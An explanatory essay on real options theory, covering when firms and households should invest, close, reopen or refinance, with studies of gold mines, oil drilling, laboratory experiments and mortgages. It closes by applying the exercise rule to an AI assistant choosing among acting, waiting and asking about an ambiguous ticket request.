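Suppose a utility owns a site with room for one power station. It can build a gas plant for $100 million or a nuclear plant for $500 million, and the choice is final. The nuclear plant would earn twice as much, so if the gas plant is worth V, the nuclear plant is worth 2V. The interest rate and the forgone-return rate δ are both 4 percent, and the volatility is 0.2. At these values, if only one type of plant were available, the utility would wait until that plant was worth twice its cost, which means building the gas plant at V = $200 million or the nuclear plant at V = $500 million.

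In 1993 Avinash Dixit proposed a simple way to combine the two. The utility first values each option separately, then waits until V reaches the threshold for the more valuable one, here the gas plant. If V is already above that threshold, the utility immediately builds whichever plant has the higher net present value. It would build the gas plant up to V = $400 million, where both plants have a net present value of $300 million, and the nuclear plant above that.

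In their paper on alternative projects, Décamps and colleagues show that this is a mistake near the point where the plants are equally good. Suppose V is $400 million and the utility waits for it to move by $10 million. The nuclear plant will bring a profit of $320 million if V rises, and the gas plant will bring $290 million if it falls. The average, $305 million, is $5 million more than the utility can get today. A move of that size takes about six days, and six days' interest on $300 million is only about $0.2 million.

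The utility gains from waiting because it can switch plants. For each dollar that V rises, the utility gains two dollars if it then builds the nuclear plant, but for each dollar that V falls, it loses only one if it builds the gas plant. Décamps and colleagues prove that investing exactly at the point of indifference is never optimal.

Applying value matching and smooth pasting at both ends of the region around that point gives the full rule for this example.

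| Value of the gas plant (V) | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below $200 million | Wait |
| $200 million to $283 million | Build the gas plant |
| $283 million to $522 million | Wait |
| Above $522 million | Build the nuclear plant |

Below $200 million, the utility waits because neither plant is valuable enough. Between $283 million and $522 million, it could build at least one of them at a good profit, but it waits to find out which one it will want. At $400 million, waiting is worth about $330 million.

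Because of the middle region, the utility may build after bad news. If V falls from $350 million to $283 million, the nuclear plant becomes so unlikely to pay off that the utility should stop waiting for it and build the gas plant. In most standard models, an investor acts only after the project's value has risen.

A second option can also delay a project that the utility would otherwise start at once. At V = $510 million, the utility would build either plant immediately if it were the only one available. With both available, it should wait a little longer for the nuclear plant, because it can still build the gas plant if V falls. But the gain from waiting is tiny at $510 million and large only near $400 million.

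Dixit's rule is correct for a utility that starts with V below $200 million, since it will build the gas plant as soon as V reaches that level. The middle region matters when the choice first arises at a higher V, for example because regulators approve the nuclear design after electricity prices have risen.

At a volatility of 0.3, the utility should wait until V reaches about $691 million and then build the nuclear plant. It should never build the gas plant. But Décamps and colleagues also consider an investor who can replace the small project later by paying the full cost of the large one. The small project is then much easier to justify, because it doesn't rule out the large one. In this example, the utility should sometimes build the gas plant however high the volatility is. At 0.3, it would build the gas plant at V = $276 million and replace it with the nuclear plant at about $1.4 billion.

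### Reselling the factory after a price fall

The widget factory from the earlier example costs $800, and next year it will be worth either $1,650 or $550. Waiting was worth more than building now ($386 compared with $300) only because the investor could get nothing back if the price fell.

Suppose she can sell the factory next year for R. She would sell only if the price falls and R is more than $550, which is what the factory would then be worth to her. The price falls with a probability of one half, so the right to resell adds 0.5 × (R − 550)/1.1 to the value of building now. It adds nothing to the value of waiting, because an investor who waits builds only after a rise, after which the price never falls. Building now is worth as much as waiting when the right to resell is worth $86, which gives R = $740. She should build this year if she can resell the factory for more than $740, which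 is 92.5 percent of her cost.

At $740, building this year and waiting would be equally expensive mistakes. If the price falls, an investor who built this year loses about $27 in present value, after selling one widget and the factory. If the price rises, an investor who waited is about $27 worse off than one who built.

The required resale price depends on when she sells. If she can first make next year's widget and sell it for $50, the factory only has to resell for $690.

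Another widget maker would pay less than either price, because the fall in the widget price affects them too, as with Pindyck's steel plant. To get either price, she needs a buyer who can use the building or machines for something else, or a seller who promised in advance to take them back.

### When the whole cost can be recovered

Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, argue against the claim that the textbook rule applies when an investor can recover everything. Dixit and Pindyck make that claim in their book, and many later writers have repeated it.

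Their firm can open and close a project as often as it likes, paying the full cost at each opening and recovering a fixed share of it at each closing. If it recovers everything, the investment is like renting a machine by the day. The firm should keep the project open exactly when current revenue covers the interest and depreciation on the capital. It doesn't need to make a forecast or calculate a present value, and uncertainty doesn't affect its decision because it has nothing at risk.

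In Davis and Cairns's numerical example, a project costs $1 million and produces 10 million units a year. The interest rate is 10 percent, the machinery doesn't wear out, and the unit price grows by an average of 9 percent a year after an adjustment for risk. The firm should wait until the price reaches 1 cent, when annual revenue equals the $100,000 in interest that the $1 million could earn. The textbook rule is to invest at a tenth of a cent, because the expected revenue then has a present value of $1 million, but the firm would be earning only $10,000 a year at that price.

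The two rules give the same threshold when the price has no expected growth. For instance, the earlier $100 project breaks even when it earns $4 a year, which is also the interest on its cost. Davis and Cairns think this coincidence has helped hide the difference between the rules.

Davis and Cairns also find that even a small loss on resale has a large effect. If the firm recovers 98 percent of its cost, it should open at 1.2 cents and close at 0.8 cents. If it recovers nothing, it should open at about 1.4 cents. The first 2 percent of unrecoverable cost therefore causes roughly half the total increase in the opening price. They conclude that a slightly irreversible investment has much in common with a completely irreversible one and nothing in common with a reversible one.

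This conclusion depends on how the price moves. In their model, the price changes continuously, so a firm that opened and closed at exactly 1 cent would do so repeatedly and lose 2 percent of its cost each time. The widget price changes only once, so the widget investor should build now whether she can recover 98 percent of her cost or all of it.

Estimates of how much firms recover vary widely. Davis and Cairns cite estimates of 87 percent for US manufacturing and 28 percent for aerospace. At 87 percent, the widget factory would sell for $696, slightly too little to justify building now if the investor has to sell before making next year's widget. At 28 percent, the right to resell would be worthless to her.

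### Entering a market and leaving it

A firm can often limit its losses without selling anything, by closing to save its running costs. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) treats an idle firm and an active firm as options on each other. The idle firm can pay to enter, the active firm can leave and become idle again, and each decision has its own threshold.

Suppose a firm makes one item a year at a running cost of $100. It can leave the market for free, but it must pay the entry cost again if it wants to come back. The interest rate is 2.5 percent, and the price of the item has no expected growth and a volatility of 0.1. Dixit's model gives these thresholds:

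| Entry cost | Price that covers running cost and interest | Price at which to enter | Price at which to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | $100.25 | $110 | $92 |
| $100 | $102.50 | $124 | $83 |
| $400 | $110 | $147 | $77 |

With an entry cost of $400, the active firm should accept losses of up to $23 a year before it leaves. If it left at $95, it would have to pay the $400 again to profit from a later recovery in the price. At prices between $77 and $147, the firm should keep operating if it is already active and stay out if it is not.

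Dixit notes that this gap is significant even when sunk costs are small. In the table, an entry cost of $10 adds only 25 cents a year in interest, yet it puts the two thresholds $18 apart.

Economists call this *hysteresis*, an effect that persists after its cause has gone. If the price rises from $100 to $147, the firm enters, and it stays when the price returns to $100. Whether the firm should be in the market at $100 therefore depends on past prices. Pindyck's example is foreign companies' sales in the United States, which grew when the dollar was strong and persisted well after it weakened.

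Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, describes the same behavior among firms more generally. They wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before investing, and they stay in business through long periods of operating losses. The theory can explain both without assuming irrational managers, although a manager who hated admitting failure would also stay too long.

Being able to leave later lowers the threshold at which a firm should enter. The firm with the $400 entry cost should enter at $147 if it can leave, but only at about $171 if it would have to keep producing forever.

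Being able to adjust output has a similar effect. *Production Flexibility and Investment under Uncertainty* (Hagspiel, Huisman and Kort, 2009) compares a firm that can change its output at any time with one that must choose a fixed quantity when it invests. It calculates how high an index of demand must be before each firm should invest. In the paper's numerical example, both should invest at about 12.3 if there is no uncertainty. At a volatility of 0.1, the paper's formulas give 16.8 for the flexible firm and 19.1 for the fixed-output firm, and at 0.15 they give 19.2 and 27.1. In this example, flexibility lowers the demand needed to invest by more when uncertainty is greater, but greater uncertainty still makes both firms wait for higher demand.

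### Construction that can stop halfway

In all of these cases, the firm has a working project as soon as it pays. But power lines, mines and railways take years to build. *Time to build, option value, and investment decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) studies a firm that can spend only so much each year and earns nothing until the project is complete. The firm can stop at any point and resume later without losing what it has already built.

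Each payment buys the right to make the next one. If a project costs $6 million and the firm can spend at most $1 million a year, after five years it is deciding whether to spend the last $1 million. The project value at which it should continue is therefore lower near the end than at the start, so a firm may be right to finish a project it would not begin today.

Majd and Pindyck find that being able to stop and restart makes uncertainty an even stronger reason to hold back spending. The firm applies a threshold at every stage. They also find that a simple present-value rule can lead to gross overinvestment even when uncertainty is moderate.

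*The Impact of Uncertain Revenues and Costs on Time-to-Build Projects* (Kauppinen, Salo and Siddiqui, 2016) extends the model to include uncertain running costs. The prospect of lower running costs is a reason to wait if a project takes almost no time to build, but it can be a reason to start sooner if construction takes years, because costs will have fallen by the time the project opens.

### Why a long delay in construction can favor starting now

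Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that greater uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner. In their model, a firm can't benefit from a high price until construction is complete, and it can abandon the project if the price turns out to be low.

For example, a smaller widget factory costs $100 to build and $60 a year to run, and its owner can close it for free. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Next year the price will rise or fall with equal probability and then stay at its new level. The table shows the value of building now and of waiting until next year's price is known, for modest and for larger price changes.

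| Construction time | Choice | Next year's price is $150 or $50 | Next year's price is $200 or $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | $390 | $640 |
| None | Wait | $405 | $655 |
| One year | Start now | $350 | $600 |
| One year | Wait | $364 | $591 |

If the investor can build the factory instantly, waiting is better in both cases, and by the same margin, as Bernanke's bad news principle implies.

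If construction takes a year, the investor should wait when the price changes are modest and start now when they are large. Larger changes increase what she can lose by waiting, because she misses a year of selling at the high price, which would earn her $90 in profit at a price of $150 and $140 at $200. They don't add to her loss from starting early, because she closes the factory whether the price falls to $50 or to $0.

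Both features are necessary. If she had to keep the slow factory running, starting now would be worth $300 with either pair of prices. Greater uncertainty would then only make waiting more attractive.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. In this version, uncertainty always discourages investment if construction is short enough. Once construction is long enough, a little uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it, and the range of uncertainty that encourages investment widens as construction takes longer.

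According to Kauppinen and colleagues, Majd and Pindyck's model suits projects that a firm can stop between stages or, ideally, during them. The harder it is to stop construction once it has started, the more appropriate Bar-Ilan and Strange's model becomes.

Copper mining comes close to Bar-Ilan and Strange's assumptions. A mine's processing plant takes about two years to build, and its owner can still postpone or abandon the mine when the plant is nearly finished. In 2013, for example, Chile's copper commission announced that several mining projects due to open that year would be delayed after prices fell. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, Marmer and Slade (2018) studied 340 US copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986. They found that companies were more likely to go ahead with a mine when recent copper prices had been more volatile, and that greater uncertainty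 lowered the price at which many mines went ahead.

The result is good evidence that the reversal can happen in practice, but its details are less certain. Marmer and Slade don't know when each company decided to build, so they assume it was two years before the mine opened. The positive effect remains if they assume one year or three, though it is weaker at three. They also report that studies of oil and gas drilling, which is a quicker and smaller commitment, find the usual negative relationship, although it isn't always statistically significant.

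### Options that acting opens

An investor who builds now gives up the right to build later but may gain the right to sell or close. An earlier result was that the option to disinvest encourages investment. Abel and colleagues also find that the option to expand later generally discourages it. Larger price changes make both options more valuable, so the effect of uncertainty on investment depends on both.

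We can show each effect separately using the original $800 factory. Next year's price is $150 or $50 in the first case, as before, and $170 or $30 in the second. The resale price is $740.

| What the investor can do | Choice | Next year's price is $150 or $50 | Next year's price is $170 or $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, but not resell | Build now | $300 | $300 |
| | Wait | $386 | $486 |
| Resell, but not wait | Build now | $386 | $486 |
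| | Never build | $0 | $0 |
| Wait and resell | Build now | $386 | $486 |
| | Wait | $386 | $486 |

Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting if she can only wait. If she can only resell, it strengthens the case for building, and she would pay up to $100 more for the factory. If she can do both, the effects cancel, including at a resale price of $600, where waiting is better by about $64 with either pair of prices.

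They cancel because the resale price is fixed. If the only buyers are other widget makers, the resale price falls along with the price of widgets. The right to sell is then worth nothing when she needs it, so uncertainty favors waiting again.

The option to expand discourages investment only if the investor will have it whether or not she invests now. Some options are available only to those who have already started. The investor described earlier, for example, had to buy a tenth of a company to find out whether to buy the rest, and the chance to expand was her only reason for making the first purchase.

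## Do firms and people act at the right time?

Few firms calculate an exercise threshold. *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) cites surveys in which fewer than 30 percent of large corporations used real options theory at all. Firms and people might still act at about the right time, guided by habit or experience.

Studies have found people acting both too early and too late. Inexperienced investors in a laboratory acted too soon, while many American households had not refinanced their mortgages when they should have. Oil companies in Texas responded to changes in uncertainty by about the right amount. How much an error matters depends on how far the investor's threshold is from the correct one, and on whether it is too high or too low.

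### What a wrong threshold costs

In the earlier table of triggers for the $100 project, the correct threshold is 2I. An investor who acts at 1.5I or waits until 3I loses only about a ninth of the option's value. She loses almost half if she acts at 1.2I, and would have to wait until 6I to lose as much by acting too late.

Errors cost more near break-even because the profit there is small. Lowering the trigger from 1.2I to 1.1I halves the profit but raises the expected discount factor only from 0.69 to 0.83.

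McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, calculated how far an investor can stray from the correct threshold in several cases. The projects in the next table have no expected growth, and the interest rate is 8 percent. Their correct thresholds differ because their discount rates and volatility differ.

| Correct threshold | Option value at break-even, per unit of cost | Thresholds that keep at least 90% of it | Thresholds that keep at least 50% of it |
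|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32I | 0.10 | 1.19I to 1.53I | 1.07I to 2.09I |
| 1.63I | 0.18 | 1.35I to 2.12I | 1.12I to 3.81I |
| 2.00I | 0.25 | 1.52I to 2.92I | 1.17I to 6.83I |
| 2.96I | 0.38 | 1.91I to 5.52I | 1.28I to 23.71I |

The acceptable range is wider for more valuable options. It also extends further above the correct threshold than below it, so waiting too long usually costs less than acting too soon by the same amount. McDonald warns that the range would be narrower, especially at the top, if the project's income tended to return to a normal level, because an investor holding out for a very high value would rarely see it.

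Firms also have a harder time learning the right threshold from experience, because a company that invests at 1.5I and a rival that waits for 3I would earn about the same on average from projects like the one in the third row. Neither could tell from its profits that it was wrong, although a company that invested at break-even might notice that its projects earned nothing extra.

### Why a high hurdle rate can be a good rule

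Many firms set their *hurdle rate*, the minimum return a project must promise, well above their cost of capital. McDonald cites a 1987 survey by Lawrence Summers in which 23 percent of the corporations used discount rates above 19 percent. Finance textbooks treat such rates as a mistake because they lead firms to reject projects with positive net present values. McDonald argues that this mistake may roughly offset another, ignoring the value of waiting.

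If a project's income is level, its return is its yearly income divided by its cost. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the $100 project is worth $200 when it earns $8 a year, which is a return of 8 percent. A firm that requires an 8 percent return will therefore invest when the project's value reaches 2I, even if it knows nothing about option value. For any project with level income, a firm invests when value divided by cost reaches the hurdle rate divided by the discount rate.

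However, firms usually apply one hurdle rate to many projects, and the correct rate differs between them. McDonald tested a hurdle rate of 20 percent and a rule to invest when a project is worth one and a half times its cost. The next table applies both rules to projects with constant expected income and a volatility of 0.3, again with an interest rate of 8 percent.

| Project's discount rate | Correct threshold | Threshold under the 20% hurdle rate | Option value kept with the hurdle rate | Option value kept by investing at 1.5I |
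|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.08I | 2.50I | 97% | 87% |
| 12% | 1.63I | 1.67I | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 16% | 1.43I | 1.25I | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 1.32I | 1.00I | 0% | 93% |

The hurdle rate works well for the first three projects because a higher discount rate lowers both the correct threshold and the one the firm uses. It fails completely for the last project. When the hurdle rate is no higher than the project's true discount rate, the firm follows the textbook rule and invests at break-even.

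McDonald suggests using whichever of the two rules gives the higher threshold. In the cases he examined, this kept at least 85 percent of the option's value, except when volatility was only 0.2. At that volatility, the 20 percent hurdle rate makes firms wait too long, and it would do worse still for safer projects. The results change little if the firm can recover part of its cost. When it could get back half, the hurdle rate still kept at least 90 percent of the value at a volatility of 0.3 and discount rates from 8 to 16 percent.

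McDonald tested the rules on hypothetical projects, so his results show that high hurdle rates can be sensible, but not that firms adopt them for this reason. Managers might also set a high rate because they distrust optimistic forecasts from people who want their projects approved, or because they can't fund every good project. McDonald guesses that managers copy whatever seems to work at their own company and at others.

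Summers's survey suggests that firms don't adjust for option value very carefully. Of the corporations that replied, 94 percent discounted all cash flows at the same rate, whatever their risk. But at a discount rate of 12 percent, the best hurdle rate for a project with level income is 16 percent if its volatility is 0.2 and 24 percent if it is 0.4. A firm that requires 20 percent from both will wait too long to invest in the safer project and invest too early in the riskier one.

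A hurdle rate is also a poor guide to a project whose main benefit is the chance to make further investments, such as buying the first tenth of a company in the earlier example. If managers leave that chance out of their forecasts, a high hurdle rate will delay the project even more.

### Gold mines that stay open and gold mines that stay closed

To find out what firms do, researchers need decisions they can see and date. Mining companies provide them when they close a mine because the price of its metal has fallen, or reopen it after the price recovers. These are the exit and entry decisions described earlier.

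In *When are real options exercised?* (1999 draft, published in 2002), Moel and Tufano followed 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They searched company statements and news reports for the reason for each closing, because a mine may also close when it floods or runs out of ore. They counted 86 closings that companies blamed on the low gold price and 10 reopenings for economic reasons.

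The price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, while the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 percent to 16 percent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened, which is the hysteresis that the theory predicts. In one of Moel and Tufano's statistical models, a mine with average characteristics had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, but only a 16 percent chance if it had been closed.

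Hysteresis alone is weak evidence that managers follow the theory, since a manager who simply disliked change would produce it too. Moel and Tufano therefore looked at the volatility of the gold price. Under the theory, greater volatility should make firms slower both to close an open mine and to reopen a closed one. A manager who recalculated a mine's net present value each year and ignored option value would have no reason to respond to volatility.

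The results for open mines support the theory. When volatility was one standard deviation above its average, an open mine's chance of staying open rose from 91.5 to 94 percent, so its chance of closing fell by nearly a third. For closed mines, the estimated effect was also in the predicted direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With only 10 economic reopenings, the data contain little information about when firms reopen mines.

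Moel and Tufano also found that a firm's decision about one mine depended on the rest of its business, whereas the standard model assumes that firms decide about each mine in isolation. An open mine was more likely to stay open if its owner's other mines had low costs, or if the owner was more profitable overall. Companies with a single mine were quicker to close it than companies with several. The costs of an owner's mines in other states or provinces had as much influence as the costs of its nearby mines, even though nearby mines might share a processing plant, which would be a good reason to decide about them together.

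Moel and Tufano suspect the cause is how companies allocate money internally. If so, some mines closed at the wrong time, but we can't tell which ones. Profitable companies may have supported bad mines for too long, or single-mine companies may have run out of money and closed good mines too early.

The study cannot show whether the typical mine closed at the right price. Moel and Tufano could see when a mine closed, but the right price for closing it depends on the costs of closing and reopening, which they could not observe. They used the original cost of building the mine and whether it was underground as proxies for these costs, but neither clearly predicted the firms' decisions. They also point out that any other reason for keeping a mine open, including managers' reluctance to lay people off, has the same effect in the model as a higher closing cost.

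Unobserved costs are a general problem for studies that judge whether firms act on time, since a rational delay can look irrational when the researcher has left out a cost. Moel and Tufano give the example of convertible bonds, which a company can force investors to exchange for shares. Researchers at first concluded that companies were doing this at the wrong time, but later work reconciled most of the apparent mistakes with the theory.

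### How drilling companies respond to uncertainty

Oil drilling allows a stricter test because economists can estimate how much uncertainty traders expect. An option on oil costs more when traders expect larger swings in the oil price, so economists can calculate the expected volatility, called *implied volatility*, from the option's price.

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, combined this measure with data on oil drilling in Texas and a model of when a company should drill. He found that when expected volatility changed, companies adjusted their drilling by an amount consistent with the model's optimal response. Implied volatility also explained their decisions better than measures based on past prices did. The theory predicts this because the value of waiting depends on how much prices may move in the future.

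Kellogg studied fields with a single operator, where a company has no neighbor who might drill first or reveal what is underground. This makes his test of how firms respond to price uncertainty cleaner, but his results may not hold for fields with several operators. The test measures how much firms change their behavior when volatility changes, so a company that always demanded too large a margin could still pass by raising it by the right amount when oil prices became less predictable.

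Kellogg also found that a company would lose an economically significant amount if it failed to respond to changes in volatility. This can be consistent with McDonald's finding that moderate errors cost little, because the loss depends on how far the correct threshold moves and in which direction. Suppose a firm always waits until the $100 project is worth $200, which is correct at a volatility of 0.2. If volatility rises to 0.3, the correct threshold is $276, and the firm loses about 6 percent of the option's value by staying at $200. If volatility falls to 0.1, the correct threshold is $142, and the firm loses a quarter of the value by waiting too long. Even a 6 percent loss can be a large sum for a company that drills many wells.

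Using more recent data, Dossani and Elder (2024) also found in *Uncertainty and investment* that greater uncertainty about the oil price significantly reduced drilling. They measured uncertainty from options on oil futures, and drilling from weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012, a period when companies widely used horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing. Marmer and Slade earlier found the opposite effect at copper mines, which can also be rational when construction takes years. A researcher therefore can't judge whether firms time their investments well just by checking whether uncertainty makes them wait.

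Firms also respond to each other. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied decisions to drill additional natural gas wells in shale fields. They found that a firm was much more likely to drill if its peers had done so, and that peers' decisions explained as much of its behavior as standard variables such as volatility. A neighbor's well provides information about the rock and the cost of drilling there, which can give a firm good reason to drill sooner or to give up. But a firm may also simply imitate its neighbor, in which case it repeats any mistakes the neighbor made.

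### Learning to wait in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the costs and probabilities, so they know the correct threshold. *Learning to wait* (Oprea and colleagues, 2009) reports such an experiment with 69 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

Each student played 80 rounds. At the start of a round, the computer gave her a project whose value equaled its cost. The value moved up or down by a small percentage five times a second, with a slight upward tendency, and she could watch it on a graph. If she clicked to invest, she earned the value at that moment minus the cost. But the round could end at any moment, and if she had not invested by then, she earned nothing. This risk took the place of a discount rate. Rounds lasted about half a minute or a little over a minute on average, depending on the version of the game.

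Oprea and colleagues assigned each student to one of four versions, which differed in how much the value moved, how strongly it tended to rise and how likely the round was to end. They report the results as premiums, the percentage by which the value exceeded the cost when a student invested. A premium of 80 percent corresponds to a threshold of 1.8I.

| Version | Best premium | Average in rounds 1–20 | Average in rounds 61–80 |
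|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 26% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 48% | 80% |

At first, the students acted too early in every version of the game, especially those that rewarded waiting most. None of them could have worked out the formula during the game, but by the last 20 rounds their average premium had reached the best level in the low and high versions, and about three-quarters of it or slightly more in the medium ones.

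These averages adjust for the 56 percent of rounds that ended before the student invested. Such rounds are more common among patient students, so averaging only the completed investments would make students look less patient than they were. In the high version, that average would have been 36 percent over the whole session, compared with about 60 percent after the adjustment.

Students also differed widely from one another. In the high version, individual premiums varied about four times as much in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20. By then, some students were waiting much too long while others were still investing too soon, so their errors partly canceled in the average.

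The students also responded too little to changes in the game. Larger movements in value should have raised the premium by about 32 percentage points on average, but raised it by only 22. A higher risk that the round would end should have lowered it by 31 points, but lowered it by only 20. A firm that uses one hurdle rate for all its projects makes a similar mistake by adjusting too little to differences between them.

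The students' early impatience did not cost them much money. We calculate from the formula for the value of an arbitrary trigger that a student who always invested at a premium of 48 percent in the high version would earn about 93 percent of the best possible average, and one who always invested at 26 percent in the first medium version would earn about 89 percent. The small loss may be one reason they took so many rounds to learn.

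Oprea and colleagues explain the learning by how students adjusted after each round. The graph kept moving after a student invested, so she could see how much more she would have earned by waiting. If the value rose further, she tended to demand a higher premium in the next round, and if a round ended before she had invested, she tended to accept a lower one. Students seemed to react more strongly to a dollar lost by waiting too long than to a dollar lost by investing too soon, although this difference was uncertain.

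This imbalance may have helped them. Oprea and colleagues simulated players who learned in the same way for 300 rounds, and these players ended up close to the best premium in all four versions. Simulated players who reacted equally to both kinds of loss ended up much further from it in every version except the low one. The students' rule can work well in this game because they always found out what they had missed and had another chance within a minute or so.

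### Mortgages that households should have refinanced

Most people get little practice with large decisions of this kind, and whether to refinance a mortgage is one of the largest. A homeowner with a fixed interest rate can pay a fee to replace her loan with a cheaper one when market rates fall. If she refinances as soon as the savings cover the fee, she may regret it, because rates may fall further and she would have to pay the fee again to get the lower rate.

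Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson (2013), in *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing*, derived a formula for how far the market rate should fall below the homeowner's current rate before she refinances. Leaving out taxes, it is

required fall = [φ + W(−e^(−φ))]/ψ

ψ = √(2(ρ + λ))/σ

φ = 1 + ψ(ρ + λ)κ/M

Here ρ is her discount rate, λ is the rate at which she expects to pay off the loan for other reasons, such as moving house, and σ is the yearly standard deviation of changes in the mortgage rate. The fee is κ and the remaining loan is M. W is the Lambert function, where W(x) is the number w that satisfies w·e^w = x.

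Suppose she owes $200,000, refinancing costs $4,000, her discount rate is 5 percent, λ is 10 percent, and the mortgage rate typically changes by one percentage point a year. If she refinances when rates have fallen by 0.3 points, she saves $600 in the first year. The savings shrink as she pays off the loan, so their discount rate is 15 percent, the sum of her discount rate and λ. At that rate, they are worth exactly $4,000 in total. Under the textbook rule she would refinance at any larger fall, but under the formula she should wait for a fall of about 1.16 points, when the savings are worth almost four times the fee.

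Keys, Pope and Pope (2016), in *Failure to refinance*, applied this rule to a random sample of US mortgages outstanding in December 2010. Among households that were able to refinance and should have done so, about 20 percent had not. The median household in this group would have saved $160 a month, or $11,500 in present value over the rest of the loan.

The hope of even lower rates does not justify their delay, because the rule already accounts for that possibility. The data cover a single date, so they don't show how long each household had been delaying. A household that refinanced a few months later lost $160 for each month it waited, and only one that never refinanced lost the full $11,500. Some households may also have had costs that the researchers couldn't see, such as time spent on paperwork. For the median household, those costs would have to be very large to make refinancing a bad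 idea.

Another study of borrowers, *Why Do Borrowers Make Mortgage Refinancing Mistakes?*, finds that about 57 percent refinanced suboptimally, judged by an approximation of the best rule. Half of all borrowers chose the wrong rate at which to refinance, and 17 percent waited too long. These figures include 10 percent who did both. Financially sophisticated borrowers made smaller mistakes.

The two errors need different remedies. A borrower who aims for the wrong rate needs a better rule, while one who doesn't act in time may need only a reminder or a lender that makes refinancing easier.

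Homeowners and the students in the laboratory may differ partly because of feedback and attention. A student watched a single graph, had nothing else to decide and saw the result of every choice. A homeowner has to keep track of interest rates on her own, may refinance only once or twice in her life, and is never told how much money she failed to save. An oil company that drills many wells is closer to the student's position, and it can also pay people to watch prices.

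### Paying to keep options open

In the mortgage example, the homeowner can keep her option at no cost beyond the savings she gives up. Other options disappear unless their holder spends time or money on them. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely used four experiments with a computer game to study how people treat such options.

Players had a limited number of clicks. They could click on a door to enter a room, then click inside it to earn small random amounts of money. Moving to another room used up a click that could have earned money. In one version all the doors stayed available, while in another a door the player neglected gradually shrank and then vanished.

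Players spent more effort and money on keeping doors available when the doors were at risk of disappearing, even if the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They still did this when they had more experience, received information about the payoffs, or faced a more obvious cost of switching.

Under real options theory, it is worth paying to keep an option, up to the amount that the option adds to the expected payoff. Suppose a player knows that two rooms both pay an average of 3 cents per click. The right to switch is then worth nothing to her, and each visit she makes only to keep the other door open costs her 3 cents. If she knew nothing about the other room, a few visits could be worthwhile, because she might discover that it paid more. Once she knows what both rooms pay, she no longer has this reason to visit, but Shin and Ariely found that people kept paying anyway. Their last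 experiment offers initial evidence that players were trying to avoid losing a door rather than to stay flexible.

The threat of losing an option can therefore make people act too soon or hold on to the option too long. The students in Oprea and colleagues' experiment could escape the threat only by investing, and at first they invested too soon. Shin and Ariely's players could keep an option available by paying a small amount each time, and they kept paying for options they had little reason to use.

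## When an assistant should stop keeping a person's options open

An AI assistant that is unsure what a person wants can act too soon on a guess. It can also leave the person worse off by keeping every option open for too long, much as players in Shin and Ariely's experiment lost earnings by keeping doors from disappearing. The exercise rule can help the assistant decide when to act, but first we have to define the rule's terms for this setting.

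### Translating the exercise rule

| Real option | Assistant with an unclear request |
|---|---|
| Exercise | Acting for one goal, which puts the others further out of reach |
| Project value (V) | Expected benefit to the person of acting now on the best guess |
| Sunk cost (I) | What the person cannot recover once the assistant has acted |
| Forgone-return rate (δ) | What the person loses while she waits for help |
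| News | Anything that reveals the goal, such as an answer, a correction or something she does |
| Exercise threshold (V*) | The confidence at which acting is as good as waiting or asking |

Several parts of this translation are already in print. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies Dixit and Pindyck's idea that committing destroys an option to irreversible actions on a computer. In *Value of Information* (2026), the assistant asks the question whose expected benefit to its decision most exceeds the question's cost, and acts when no question is worth its cost. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in an *assistance game*, a model in which the assistant shares the person's goal but has to infer what it is. Eric Horvitz had already argued in 1999 for using decision theory to choose between acting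 and engaging the user, and Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes his LookOut assistant, which chose when to start a dialog and when to intervene.

These rules compare asking with acting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, add a penalty for each period of delay, but their agents can't act on a guess, because a task stays unfinished until someone supplies the missing information. Two steps are therefore inferences from this work and real options theory, not published results: treating the person's loss while she waits as the counterpart of δ, and comparing acting, waiting and asking in a single calculation.

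### A ticket to one of two towns

Suppose a person asks an assistant to buy a coach ticket to Newport, and the coach company serves two towns of that name. The assistant's best guess is right with probability p. The ticket is nonrefundable, so buying the wrong one costs R = $16 more than buying the right one. The fare rises by d = $1 an hour until she has a ticket. Each hour there is a chance q = 0.5 that the assistant learns which town she means without asking, for instance because she forwards a hotel booking. Asking her takes k = $0.50 worth of her time, and she answers correctly at once.

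We can ignore discounting over a few hours. Compared with buying the right ticket immediately, the expected costs are:

- (1 − p)R for acting now;
- d/q for waiting until the goal reveals itself, which takes 1/q hours on average;
- k for asking.

The assistant should choose whichever is smallest.

| Probability that the guess is right | Act | Wait | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $3.20 | $2.00 | $0.50 | Ask |
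| 0.90 | $1.60 | $2.00 | $0.50 | Ask |
| 0.98 | $0.32 | $2.00 | $0.50 | Act |

Acting is best once p reaches 1 − k/R, or about 0.97. If the assistant can't reach her, it has to choose between acting and waiting, and the threshold falls to 1 − d/(qR) = 0.875.

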